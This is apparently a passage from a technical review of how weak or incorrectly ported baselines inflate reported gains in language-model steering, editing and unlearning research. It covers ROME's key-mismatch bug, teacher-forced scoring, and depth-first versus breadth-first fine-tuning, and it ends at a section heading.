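# Weak and badly ported baselines in research on steering, editing and unlearning language models

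## Steering, editing and unlearning, and what a comparison has to show

Steering, model editing and unlearning change how a trained language model behaves without retraining it from scratch. Steering alters the model's internal signals or output probabilities while it runs, without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training). Model editing changes a small part of the weights so that the model outputs a new fact and its other knowledge stays the same. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen data or knowledge. Researchers use these *intervention methods* to correct outdated facts, remove private data or reduce toxic output, among other things.

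A paper that proposes a new intervention method usually shows that it beats some *baselines*, meaning older or simpler methods put through the same test. The researchers proposing the new method tend to run those baselines themselves, often after rewriting or adapting the code. If this makes a baseline perform worse than it should, the new method looks better than it is. To see how easily this happens, readers need to know roughly what the methods do inside a model.

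### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the 2019 model on which much editing research began, has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP block handles each token separately, multiplying its vector by one matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function, and multiplying the result by a second matrix.

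Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that for a given token at layer l

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where h is the vector, a the output of attention and m the output of the MLP block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream* and describe it as a communication channel, since every layer reads from it and writes to it. After the last layer the model converts the sum into a probability for each possible next token. The intermediate vectors are *activations*. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed.

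Steering usually works by adding a vector to the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum of contributions, later layers process the added vector like any other.

### Steering: adding a vector

Steering usually replaces an activation h with h + αw, where w is the *steering vector* and α sets the strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built w from only two prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer, and subtracted the second recording from the first. They then scaled the difference and added it at the same layer while the model continued other text. After the opening "I hate you because", the steered model produced a declaration of love instead of the insult it produced without steering. A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2 XL, raised the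 share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

That result depends on finding the best layer. The wedding effect increased up to layer 6 and then declined, and Turner and colleagues tuned both the layer and the strength. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took w as the average difference over many prompt pairs and tried every layer. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13-billion-parameter model. Large values of α degraded the text. A steering baseline therefore has at least two settings that can ruin it, the layer and the strength. *OPIUM* (2026) still starts from a vector of the same kind and adds it to the residual stream in the same way.

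### Editing: changing one matrix

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME and the later MEMIT and AlphaEdit are locate-then-edit methods, which pick one or more layers thought to store a fact and compute a weight change there. ROME treats W, the second matrix of an MLP block, as a lookup table. The input is a vector k (the key) that represents the subject, and the output is a vector v (the value) that carries facts about the subject.

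Suppose the edit is to move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. ROME records k at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several random lead-in texts. It then searches for a v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the block's normal output. Finally, it changes W so that Wk = v, while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. This step uses statistics about typical keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text.

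An edit that only changes the answer to one exact sentence is of little use, so researchers score edits on three properties. *Efficacy* means the model gives the new fact in response to the prompt used for the edit. *Generalisation* means it also does so when the prompt is reworded. *Specificity* means facts about other subjects stay the same. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, uses Michael Jordan as an example. After an edit that makes him a baseball player, the model should name baseball in the original sentence and in a rephrased question, and should still give the right sport for Kobe Bryant.

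Research on editing mostly uses two test sets, zsRE and CounterFact. ZsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is a question-answering set in which each fact comes with a paraphrase and an unrelated fact that should not change. CounterFact contains 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert, rephrasings, and prompts about similar subjects. ZsRE is stricter because the right answer must be the model's top prediction, while an edit counts on CounterFact if the new answer merely becomes more probable than the old one.

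CounterFact's overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity, so it drops sharply when any one of them is low. In the ROME paper, plain fine-tuning (further training) of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored 100 on efficacy, 96.6 on generalisation and 10.3 on specificity, but only 25.5 overall. A baseline with a single bad setting can lose most of its overall score in the same way.

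### Unlearning: training in two directions

An unlearning experiment starts from a *forget set*, the data whose influence should go, and a *retain set*, whose knowledge should stay. A standard method is gradient difference. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, write the quantity that training minimises as

L_diff = −L(forget set) + L(retain set)

where the loss L is large when the model gives the correct answers a low probability. The minus sign turns training around on the forget set, so the loss rises there while it falls, or at least stays low, on the retain set. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, put a weight λ in front of the retain term to set the balance.

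The forget term has no lower bound, because a loss can grow without limit. Whether the model loses only the forget data or everything else too therefore depends on λ, the learning rate and the stopping point. Maini and colleagues tried four unlearning methods and saw models begin to produce gibberish after as few as two passes through the forget set.

Their test set, also called TOFU, consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. The model first learns about all 200 authors and then has to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them, called the forget set. Since the authors are fictitious, the experimenter knows exactly where the model's knowledge of them came from, and can train a reference model without the forget set. *Forget quality* is the result of a statistical test for a difference between the unlearned model and that reference. *Model utility* measures performance on everything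 else. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning algorithms on language models.

### Why authors rebuild their baselines

Most intervention methods are harder to move between models than prompts are, because their code has to find a particular matrix or activation. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the matrix that ROME edits is called `c_proj` in GPT-2, `fc_out` in GPT-J and `down_proj` in Llama, and GPT-2 stores it transposed. ROME's code also has to find the last token of the subject, but tokenizers split names into tokens differently, and some add a marker at the start that shifts every position by one.

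Models also differ in layout. GPT-J has 28 layers to GPT-2 XL's 48, and it computes attention and the MLP block in parallel instead of one after the other. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, an architecture with no separate MLP blocks, which requires first deciding which matrix to treat as the lookup table. Developers release new models every few months, so a method published for one model soon needs a *port*, an adaptation of its code to another.

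Published settings can conflict. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives layer 6 as ROME's default for GPT-J, and the MEMIT paper gives layer 5. One paper may count layers from 1 and the other from 0, but anyone copying the number has to check whether that explains the difference.

The original ROME comparison is a fairly careful example of normal practice. Meng and colleagues searched for the best layer for their fine-tuning baselines, and they retrained two rival editors, KE and MEND, on data from the test sets to make the comparison fairer. But KE's official code did not edit GPT-2, so they used a *reimplementation* (a version written or adapted by someone else) from the group behind MEND. For Knowledge Neurons, a method first demonstrated on the older model BERT, they used EleutherAI's reimplementation with its default settings. Knowledge Neurons scored 35.6 on CounterFact, compared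 with 30.5 for unedited GPT-2 XL and 89.2 for ROME. A reader cannot tell from these scores alone whether Knowledge Neurons edits poorly in general, edits GPT-2 XL poorly, or needed other settings.

Authors can avoid rebuilding a baseline by copying its published scores or leaving it out, but either choice weakens the comparison. Turner and colleagues took the toxicity scores of several rivals from earlier papers, so their table compares a rival running on GPT-2 Medium with their own method running on OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. The MEMIT paper omitted the editor SERAC because SERAC had no public code. Shared libraries help, but they can contain errors, and a paper that misses one may report a misleadingly low score for a baseline. *CounterMoral* (2026) mentions in a footnote that MEND performed unexpectedly badly, probably because of an implementation error in the library, and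 leaves MEND out of the evaluation.

### The reported gain and the fair gain

Let m be the new method's score and b the baseline's score, both as printed in the paper. The *reported gain* is m − b. Now let b* be the score that the baseline reaches when someone implements, ports and tunes it correctly. The fair gain is m − b*, and the inflation is the difference between the two gains:

(m − b) − (m − b*) = b* − b

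The new method's score cancels out, so the size of the inflation depends only on the baseline. The paper's own table doesn't include b*, so someone has to run the baseline again to calculate the inflation.

In an invented example, a new editor scores m = 90 and the baseline scores b = 60, for a reported gain of 30 points. A correct version of the baseline scores b* = 85, so the fair gain is 5 points and the faulty baseline inflated the reported gain by 25. The new editor still scores higher, though few people would switch methods for that margin. If b* were 92, the baseline would rank above the new editor.

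The formula assumes that correcting the baseline leaves m unchanged. If the new method builds on the same faulty code, that assumption fails and both need a rerun. For a measure such as toxicity, where lower is better, the signs flip. More tuning will often raise b* a little further, so it is reasonable to define b* as the score that the baseline reaches with the same *tuning budget* as the new method, meaning the same number of settings tried or the same computing time.

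Unlearning methods are also hard to compare because one may remove more while another retains more, which leaves no single score to compare. Wang and colleagues blend each unlearned model's weights with the original model's until its performance on the data it should retain is close to the original's. They then compare only how much each method removes.

### Four causes of a low baseline

**Official code can depart from the published method.** In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that ROME's released code used two different versions of the key where the published equation has one. In *sequential editing*, which applies many edits to the same model one after another, using a single version throughout raised ROME's score after 5,000 edits to GPT-J from 57.5 to 80.2. Anyone who used the original code as a sequential-editing baseline was therefore largely measuring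 the effect of this error.

A **broken port** is code that is right for the model it was written for but wrong for the next one. It may well run without an error message while editing an unsuitable layer or reading an activation one token too early. In the ROME paper's searches, the best single layer for plain fine-tuning was layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J, so a port that kept the old layer number would have weakened the baseline without any visible sign. This example suggests that a bad port can't always be clearly distinguished from bad tuning.

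**Unequal tuning.** Authors know their own method best and spend the most time on it. On TOFU, Maini and colleagues ran all four of their unlearning methods at one learning rate and gave the two terms of gradient difference equal weight. They called these baselines weak and proposed no rival method, so they didn't exaggerate the advantage of a new one. Later authors could do so if they take such settings as the best the old methods can do. After a wide search, Wang and colleagues recommended λ = 2 for gradient difference and concluded that well-tuned variants of this older approach could compete with newer methods and perhaps outperform them.

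**A missing simple competitor.** A comparison can include only sound baselines and still omit the one that matters. Turner and colleagues did not compare their steering method with fine-tuning, saying they wanted lighter interventions. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) later found in *AXBENCH* that plain prompting beat all the steering methods they tested. In editing, Meng and colleagues did include fine-tuning in the MEMIT comparison. At 10,000 zsRE edits it reached 69.6% efficacy, against 21.0% for ROME and 19.4% for MEND, a result that a table with only specialised editors would have hidden. However, after 10,000 CounterFact edits, the fine-tuned model could no longer generate usable text.

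None of this implies fraud, which requires an intention to deceive. The error in ROME's code lowered ROME's own scores. Even for single edits to GPT-J, Gupta and colleagues measured an overall score of 89.3 with the original code and 92.2 with the corrected code. Honest researchers who publish their code can still report an inflated gain, and others can show that it is inflated by rerunning the comparison, without judging anyone's motives.

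A low baseline score can also be correct. Some methods still fail on a new model or a harder test after someone has checked the code, repaired the port and tuned the settings. In that case b equals b*, and the reported gain is fair. In sequential editing with ROME, the correction recovered about 23 points, but GPT-J still deteriorated as the edits accumulated. Gupta and colleagues regard that remaining decline as a limitation of ROME itself.

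## Checking that the code computes the published method

Anyone who reruns a baseline should first compare its code with the paper's equations, because tuning won't fix a formula that the code gets wrong. They should also check the scoring code, since a correctly implemented method can still get a misleading score. Researchers have found both kinds of error in model editing. The best-documented one is in ROME, one of the most widely used editing baselines.

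### ROME's update, term by term

ROME changes one matrix W so that the subject's key produces the new value v. Since the activation at the subject's last token depends on the text before it, the key is an average over random lead-in texts. (In their main text Meng and colleagues give 50 lead-ins of 2 to 10 tokens and in the appendix 20, so a careful reimplementer has to look at the code anyway.) If k̄ is the averaged key, the change to the matrix is

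Δ = (v − Wk̄)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (C⁻¹k̄)ᵀk̄

and the edited matrix is W + Δ.

The term v − Wk̄ is the gap between the target output and the matrix's current output. The row vector (C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ determines which keys the change affects. C holds statistics about typical keys, and multiplying by its inverse turns the row away from common directions so that the edit disturbs other facts less. The denominator is a single number that scales the change to close the gap exactly. Multiplying Δ by k̄ cancels the denominator and leaves v − Wk̄, so (W + Δ)k̄ = v.

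The key appears four times in this formula. The mismatch that Gupta and colleagues found in the released code affects two of those places, where the code uses k₀, the key from the bare prompt without any lead-in text:

Δ_code = (v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (C⁻¹k̄)ᵀk₀

The mistake is easy to miss because the code splits the calculation between two files, and neither looks wrong on its own. One file averages the key, while the other reads it again from the bare prompt. The usual efficacy tests don't reveal the mistake either. They use the bare prompt, which still gets exactly the value it should because Δ_code k₀ = v − Wk₀.

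### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the averaged key is (1, 0), the bare-prompt key is (0.01, 1), and C is the identity matrix, so it drops out. Let r be the gap in the output, assumed equal for both keys. The published formula has the denominator (1, 0)·(1, 0) = 1 and gives a change of r(1, 0). The released code has the denominator (1, 0)·(0.01, 1) = 0.01 and gives a change of 100r(1, 0), a hundred times larger.

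| Keys in the formula | Relative size of the change | Output shift with lead-in text | Output shift for the bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged key throughout | 1 | r | 0.01r |
| Both keys, as in the released code | 100 | 100r | r |
| Bare-prompt key throughout | about 1 | about 0.01r | r |

With mixed keys, the bare prompt gets the right shift, r, but almost everything else goes wrong. For example, an unrelated subject with the key (0.5, 0.5) has its output shifted by 50r, where the published formula would shift it by 0.5r. Later layers then receive vectors unlike any in training. If the two keys are nearly equal, the denominator stays close to its proper value and the error does little harm. This is the case for most facts, which helps explain how the code could look sound for so long.

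### From "fundamental limitation" to coding error

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reported the damage in January 2024, two months before *Rebuilding ROME* identified the cause. The researchers ran the default code from ROME's authors on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, applying each of four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts one edit at a time. ROME inserted nearly every fact until a breaking point, which could come after 100 edits or after 1,000. The model then abruptly lost its earlier edits, failed at ordinary language tasks and became harder to edit.

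Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli traced each collapse to the edit of a single fact. The same edit also broke a previously unedited model, so accumulated damage from earlier edits could not be the explanation. On average, these *disabling edits*, as they named them, moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as normal edits did. They called this "a fundamental limitation of ROME", but their experiments could not show whether the fault lay in the method or in the code that implemented it.

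Two of the three authors, working with Sidharth Baskaran, overturned the conclusion in March. They first looked for a cause of the sudden collapses in ROME's mathematics, found none, and then compared the equation with the code. They wrote two consistent versions: r-ROME uses the averaged key throughout, as the paper's equation requires, and p-ROME uses the bare-prompt key throughout. With r-ROME, the weight changes were orders of magnitude smaller and the sudden collapses disappeared.

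| CounterFact test | Original code | r-ROME | p-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 5,000 separate edits, overall score | 89.35 | 89.18 | 87.15 |
| GPT-J, 5,000 separate edits, overall score | 89.32 | 92.22 | 91.42 |
| GPT-J, 5,000 sequential edits, overall score | 57.53 | 80.20 | 75.64 |
| — efficacy | 62.43 | 97.92 | 99.94 |
| — generalisation | 59.12 | 96.23 | 94.05 |
| — specificity | 52.05 | 59.52 | 52.57 |

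On GPT-2 XL with separate edits, the faulty code scores slightly higher than the corrected code and matches the 89.2 that Meng and colleagues published. They had also tested ROME without lead-in texts, which should make the two keys identical, and the score fell to 86.1. A developer who judged by single edits on that model would have seen no reason to change the code. The error is clear in sequential editing, where the correction restores efficacy and generalisation almost completely. Specificity stays below 60 even with the correction, so a long run of edits still damages facts about other subjects.

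### Why only some facts break the model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same mismatch and examined why it is harmless for most facts. They compared facts known to cause a collapse with 1,000 ordinary ones. The denominator averaged 0.04 for the collapse cases and 9.60 for the ordinary facts in GPT-2 XL, and 0.04 and 12.78 in GPT-J. The numerators differed by at most a factor of about two in these models, so nearly all of the excess came from the very small denominators.

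In almost every collapse case in these two models, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. Each token's activations in such models depend only on itself and earlier tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens, and its activations are quite unlike those of later ones. When lead-in text precedes the same subject, its activation is ordinary. The averaged key and the bare-prompt key therefore point in very different directions, as in the two-dimensional example.

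Llama-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 don't break on these facts because their tokenizers put a special marker at the start of the input, so that the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed as well. The same faulty code can therefore look sound on Llama and broken on GPT-J. (Llama-2 has 21 collapse cases of its own in CounterFact. Their subjects end in a full stop, and nobody has explained them.)

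The repair in this study, C-ROME, makes the same change as r-ROME. The researchers measured damage by *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. GPT-2 XL has a perplexity of about 69 before editing. The worst edit with the original code raised it to 26,085, while the highest value with C-ROME in the collapse cases was 71. But C-ROME mostly failed to insert the new facts in those cases. Its success rate, or efficacy, was 5% in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama-2, whereas it usually exceeds 90% on ordinary facts.

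The first row of the small table above shows the reason. A change computed for the averaged key barely affects the output for a bare-prompt key that points in a different direction, and the efficacy test uses the bare prompt. When Yang and colleagues also put random lead-in text before the test prompt, efficacy rose to 100% in both GPT models and 91% in Llama-2, but generalisation on the collapse cases still reached only 17% to 33%. Requiring lead-in text is also awkward, since ordinary users won't type random words before a question. So the January paper was partly right, because ROME has a weakness on a small group of facts that remains after the correction. An average over 5,000 edits largely hides this weakness, which may be why r-ROME's efficacy on GPT-2 XL falls only from 99.9 to 99.0.

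### Which later comparisons used the unrepaired code

Many researchers run ROME through EasyEdit, a shared library of editing methods. In spring 2024, r-ROME co-author Akshat Gupta asked the maintainers to include the corrected version (*Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*). They agreed to add r-ROME but postponed the work because of a conference deadline. Even after r-ROME is added, a researcher who selects plain "ROME" may still get the old formula, so readers can't tell from the name in a results table which code produced the number.

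*Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) probably used the old code. It takes its ROME baseline from EasyEdit, which it describes as integrating the "released codes" of earlier methods, and it applies many edits in a row, where the error matters most. If that baseline contained the mismatch, part of the paper's gain over ROME comes from the bug.

In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) also ran ROME through EasyEdit. By the 25th sequential edit, GPT-2 XL had lost all the inserted facts and its accuracy on unrelated facts had dropped to zero. GPT-J collapsed in the same way, but MEMIT kept perfect scores on GPT-J at every recorded checkpoint. Singh attributes the difference to ROME being designed for single edits and MEMIT for many. Unrepaired code is at least as plausible an explanation, because the repaired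 version, r-ROME, kept an efficacy of 97.9 after 5,000 edits to GPT-J. However, in the January 2024 experiments, models edited with the original code usually lasted at least 100 edits, so the code's mismatch with the published method may not explain a collapse this early.

A collapse does not prove that someone used ROME's old code. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) deliberately used the repaired version and applied 1,000 edits in a row to three newer models. ROME's success rate on the usual editing test fell to between 3% and 11%. Their questions, models and scoring all differ from those in *Rebuilding ROME*, and CounterFact's probability comparison is much easier to pass than their test. The correction removes one known cause of failure, but ROME can still perform poorly at sequential editing in some settings.

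On some tests, it makes little difference whether a paper uses the original ROME or the repaired r-ROME. *InComeS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists them as separate baselines on MQuAKE, whose questions require combining several facts. On single-edit versions of the task, ROME scored 3.4 and r-ROME 5.2 with Llama-3.2-1B, while ROME scored 8.6 and r-ROME 7.0 with Qwen2.5-7B. The unedited models scored about 39, so both versions made the models much worse at the task. A reader who finds an unlabelled ROME baseline should therefore worry most about sequential editing, and should look in the code for the two keys before discounting any result.

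### What the scoring code tests

A method's code can be correct while its score supports a weaker claim than the paper makes. In the January 2024 study, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli used ROME to insert facts from zsRE's questions into GPT-2 XL. They then asked the model to complete a sentence about the same fact, and it was wrong in about 70% of cases. After one edit, for example, the model answered a question about Martha Neumark's date of birth with "1904", but continued "Martha Neumark was born on" with a day in 1869. An efficacy score on the original question would count this edit as a success.

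A more common problem arises when answers are longer than one token. In normal use, a model predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated. Many editing tests instead use *teacher forcing*, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes as joining the question to the correct answer and feeding both to the model in a single pass. The model then predicts each answer token from the question and the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have generated different ones.

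Suppose a model is edited to answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom Grete Stern married, and the tokenizer splits that name into five pieces. The edited model gets the first piece wrong. Under teacher forcing, the test replaces the mistake with the correct piece, and the model may well predict the other four correctly, for a score of 0.8. When the model generates freely, it continues from its own wrong first piece and names the wrong man.

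Yang and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by running six editing methods on three models through both the usual editing test and a more realistic one. They used zsRE, CounterFact and QAEdit, a new set of 19,249 questions drawn from ordinary question-answering benchmarks. The average success rate was 95.6% on both zsRE and QAEdit in the usual test, but fell to 43.8% on zsRE and 38.9% on QAEdit in the more realistic one.

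The ranking also changed on the realistic test. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning that trains one layer on the tokens of the new answer. On zsRE with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, FT-M scored 1.000 on the usual test and the repaired version of ROME scored 0.964. On the realistic test, FT-M fell to 0.562 and ROME to 0.741. The same reversal occurred on zsRE in the other two models. On CounterFact, FT-M lost its lead in Mistral-7B but kept it in the other two models.

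The realistic test differs from the usual one in four ways. It puts task instructions before the question, lets the model generate freely, lets it continue until it produces a stop signal, and has another language model judge the answer instead of counting matching tokens. To separate the effects of these changes, Yang and colleagues ran controlled tests on 3,000 QAEdit questions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. In their results below, each row adds one change to the row above. WISE is an editor that stores new facts in a side memory.

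| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.908 |
| Add task instructions | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.838 |
| Let the model generate freely | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.592 |
| Have a language model judge the answer | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.482 |
| Let the model run until it stops | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.108 |

FT-M scores higher than ROME under teacher forcing but lower in free generation, probably because of how FT-M is trained. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict each token of the answer from the question and the correct earlier tokens. The usual test measures those same predictions on the same question, so a perfect score shows only that training succeeded. Without task instructions, FT-M keeps its score of 1.000 in free generation because it has learned the answer to that exact prompt. Adding instructions changes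 the prompt, and the model starts to get tokens wrong. Teacher forcing replaces each wrong token with the correct one before the next prediction, whereas in free generation one wrong token can spoil the rest of the answer. With instructions, switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowers FT-M's score by 0.137 and ROME's by 0.079. ROME computes its edit over several lead-in texts, which may make it less dependent on one wording. These controlled tests used a different model and question set from the Llama-2 result on zsRE, so this explanation is likely but not proven for that result.

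The largest single drop in score comes from letting the model generate until it stops. Under teacher forcing, the output is exactly as long as the correct answer. Without that limit, an edited model often continues after the right answer with repetition, irrelevant remarks or a contradiction. One model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. Without task instructions, letting the model run until it stops lowers FT-M's score from 1.000 to 0.202 and ROME's from 0.954 to 0.478.

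It is debatable whether that should count against an editor. Text after a correct answer matters to someone who plans to deploy the model, but someone who wants to know whether the weights now hold the fact could reasonably ignore it. Automatic scoring of long answers also has its own errors. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) defends searching the generated text for the new answer as perhaps the most valid test, but finds more false positives once the text runs past 30 tokens. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out that exact matching can also reject correct answers that use a synonym. It is probably best to report free generation twice, once cut at the length of the correct answer and once with natural stopping, so that readers can tell which of the two failures occurred.

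*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* describes teacher forcing as widely adopted in editing evaluations, though *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure. Teacher forcing can mislead developers as well as readers. In *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), an edit meant to improve a small vision-language model's reading of Arabic handwriting helped under teacher forcing but lowered the score by 0.012 in generation.

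Teacher forcing raises both the baseline's score and the new method's, by different amounts, so the whole comparison needs to be rerun, whereas a bug in one baseline affects only that baseline's score.

Scoring code can test the wrong model. Singh found that with one EasyEdit setting, the editing function restores the original weights before it finishes, so any text generated afterwards comes from the unedited model and a working editor appears to do nothing. Singh also found that a library's internal score can differ widely from what the model generates. For WISE on GPT-J, 141 of 147 edits (about 96%) were successful by EasyEdit's own metric, but only 67% of the generated answers contained the new fact.

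### Checks a reader can run

The first check is to reproduce one published number on the model the code was written for. For ROME, that number is an overall CounterFact score of about 89.2 on GPT-2 XL. If the score is far from this, the likely cause is a wrong layer, a tokenizer problem or an altered library. A matching score shows that the setup agrees with the original, including any mistakes in it. The faulty code, for example, scored 89.35.

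A more direct check is to test whether the edited matrix satisfies the equation. After a ROME edit, the new matrix multiplied by the averaged key should equal v, up to rounding. With the released code, this holds only for the bare-prompt key. The test takes a few lines of code, needs no test set, and would have exposed the mismatch on the first edit for which the keys differed. Most methods with a closed formula have a similar property to test.

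The next step is to record the size of every weight change, along with the denominator if the formula has one, and to look at the largest changes instead of the average. When Gupta and colleagues plotted the size of ROME's edits, the edits that disabled the model formed a separate cluster. The sample should include prompts that begin with a one-word subject. If one edit stands out, the next test is to apply it alone to a fresh copy of the model. If the model breaks again, that edit is the cause; otherwise, accumulated damage is more likely.

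The last check is to read some generated text. The output from about twenty edits is enough to notice a model that repeats one word, and letting the model write past the expected answer shows what a teacher-forced score leaves out. It helps to run the unedited model on the same prompts with the same generation code. If both models always produce identical text, the edit was probably not applied to the model being tested. If the unedited model also writes badly, the generation code is the first thing to check. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) links a low fluency score to a fault in the generation code that does not affect the probability-based editing scores.

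## Rebuilding fine-tuning as a baseline for model editing

A baseline can match its published description and be scored correctly, yet perform far worse than it could because researchers changed how it trains when they adapted it to a new task. The clearest case is fine-tuning, the ordinary way to change a language model. Editing papers have long included it as a weak baseline and attributed its low scores to overfitting or *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier knowledge during later training.

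### A strong result in 2022

The MEMIT paper already contained evidence against this view. After 10,000 zsRE edits, plain fine-tuning had an efficacy of 69.6, more than three times that of MEND or ROME. Unedited GPT-J scored 26.4, so MEND and ROME left the model worse at these questions than it was before editing. Fine-tuning also scored 64.8 on reworded questions and 24.1 on unrelated ones, close to the unedited model's 27.0. ROME's score on unrelated questions fell to 0.9, possibly partly because of the mismatched keys in its code.

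MEMIT scored 96.7, so the paper's main claim still held. Meng and colleagues suggested in one sentence that fine-tuning did better than MEND and ROME because it applied its objective only once, to all the facts together. ROME had inserted the same facts one after another. Later editing papers mostly ran fine-tuning one fact at a time too, and it became the weak baseline again.

### Depth-first and breadth-first training

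Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, read the existing code and found that it trained on each fact until the model had memorised it, then moved on to the next and never returned to earlier ones. They call this *depth-first* training. Ordinary fine-tuning is *breadth-first*. It passes over the whole dataset several times (each pass is an *epoch*), and each update uses the average gradient of a small group of examples, a *mini-batch*. The editing code normally used a batch size of 1.

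Depth-first training imitates a stream of corrections that arrive one by one, so it's easy to see why someone would write it. The trouble is that different facts share weights. Suppose an invented model has three weights, all starting at 0, and must learn three facts:

- The output for fact A is w₁ + w₂, with a target of 2.
- The output for fact B is w₂ + w₃, with a target of −2.
- The output for fact C is w₁ + w₃, with a target of −2.

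The model answers correctly if the output has the right sign. Training on one fact changes its two weights by equal amounts until the output reaches the target.

| Stage | A (target 2) | B (target −2) | C (target −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| After training on B | 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| After training on C | −0.25 | −2.75 | −2 |
| After a second pass over all three | 1.34 | −2.47 | −2 |
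| After a third pass | 1.87 | −2.20 | −2 |

Depth-first training stops after the third row. By then, fitting B and C has changed the shared weights so much that the output for A has the wrong sign, and the model has lost its first fact. The model could fit all three facts, because the weights (1, 1, −3) satisfy every target exactly. Further passes, which depth-first training never makes, approach these weights. Real breadth-first training takes a small step on each fact instead of solving it completely, but in this example it reaches the same weights.

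### Changing only the order

Yang and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models by running each of four fine-tuning methods from the editing literature in both orders, keeping the batch size at 1 and the other settings constant.

FT-L trains part of a single layer, as FT-M does, but it uses only one token of the new answer and limits how far the weights move. The other two methods build on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights, trains two thin matrices, and adds their product to the frozen weights. AdaLoRA gives more trainable parameters to the weight matrices that seem most important. RoseLoRA makes the product sparse, so only a few weights change.

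The experiment covered three models and two datasets. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, with the depth-first score before each arrow and the breadth-first score after it. *Reliability* is another name for efficacy, measured here in free generation. *Capability* is the average score on five general tests, including school mathematics and translation. The unedited model averaged 57.3.

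| Method | zsRE reliability | zsRE generalisation | Capability after zsRE edits | CounterFact reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 | 28.3 → 39.3 | 80.0 → 99.9 |
| AdaLoRA | 3.8 → 90.5 | 3.3 → 69.7 | 44.8 → 49.9 | 8.4 → 96.3 |
| FT-L | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 15.0 → 23.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| RoseLoRA | 0.3 → 1.0 | 0.0 → 0.7 | 57.1 → 57.4 | 0.3 → 0.2 |

On zsRE, FT-M also rose from 41.1 to 100.0 in Mistral-7B and from 58.7 to 99.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. AdaLoRA went from below 4 to about 90 in both. Low-rank fine-tuning can therefore edit facts, although AdaLoRA's depth-first scores alone would suggest that it can't.

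Yang and colleagues also measured the overwriting directly. They divided 1,000 zsRE facts into five equal groups and tracked FT-M's success rate on each group in Llama-3. After depth-first training, the rate was 0.51 on the first group, 0.71 on the second, and 0.96 on the last. The five rates average 0.76, which agrees with the 75.3 in the table. After five breadth-first epochs, the rate on every group was between 0.97 and 0.99.

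Breadth-first training made the edits succeed, but it did not reliably preserve the model's other capabilities. With FT-M, Llama-3's capability was still 18 points below that of the unedited model, and Mistral-7B's fell slightly on zsRE, from 18.1 to 15.6. With AdaLoRA, Llama-3's capability dropped from 49.9 to 39.3 on CounterFact.

### Why FT-L and RoseLoRA stay near zero

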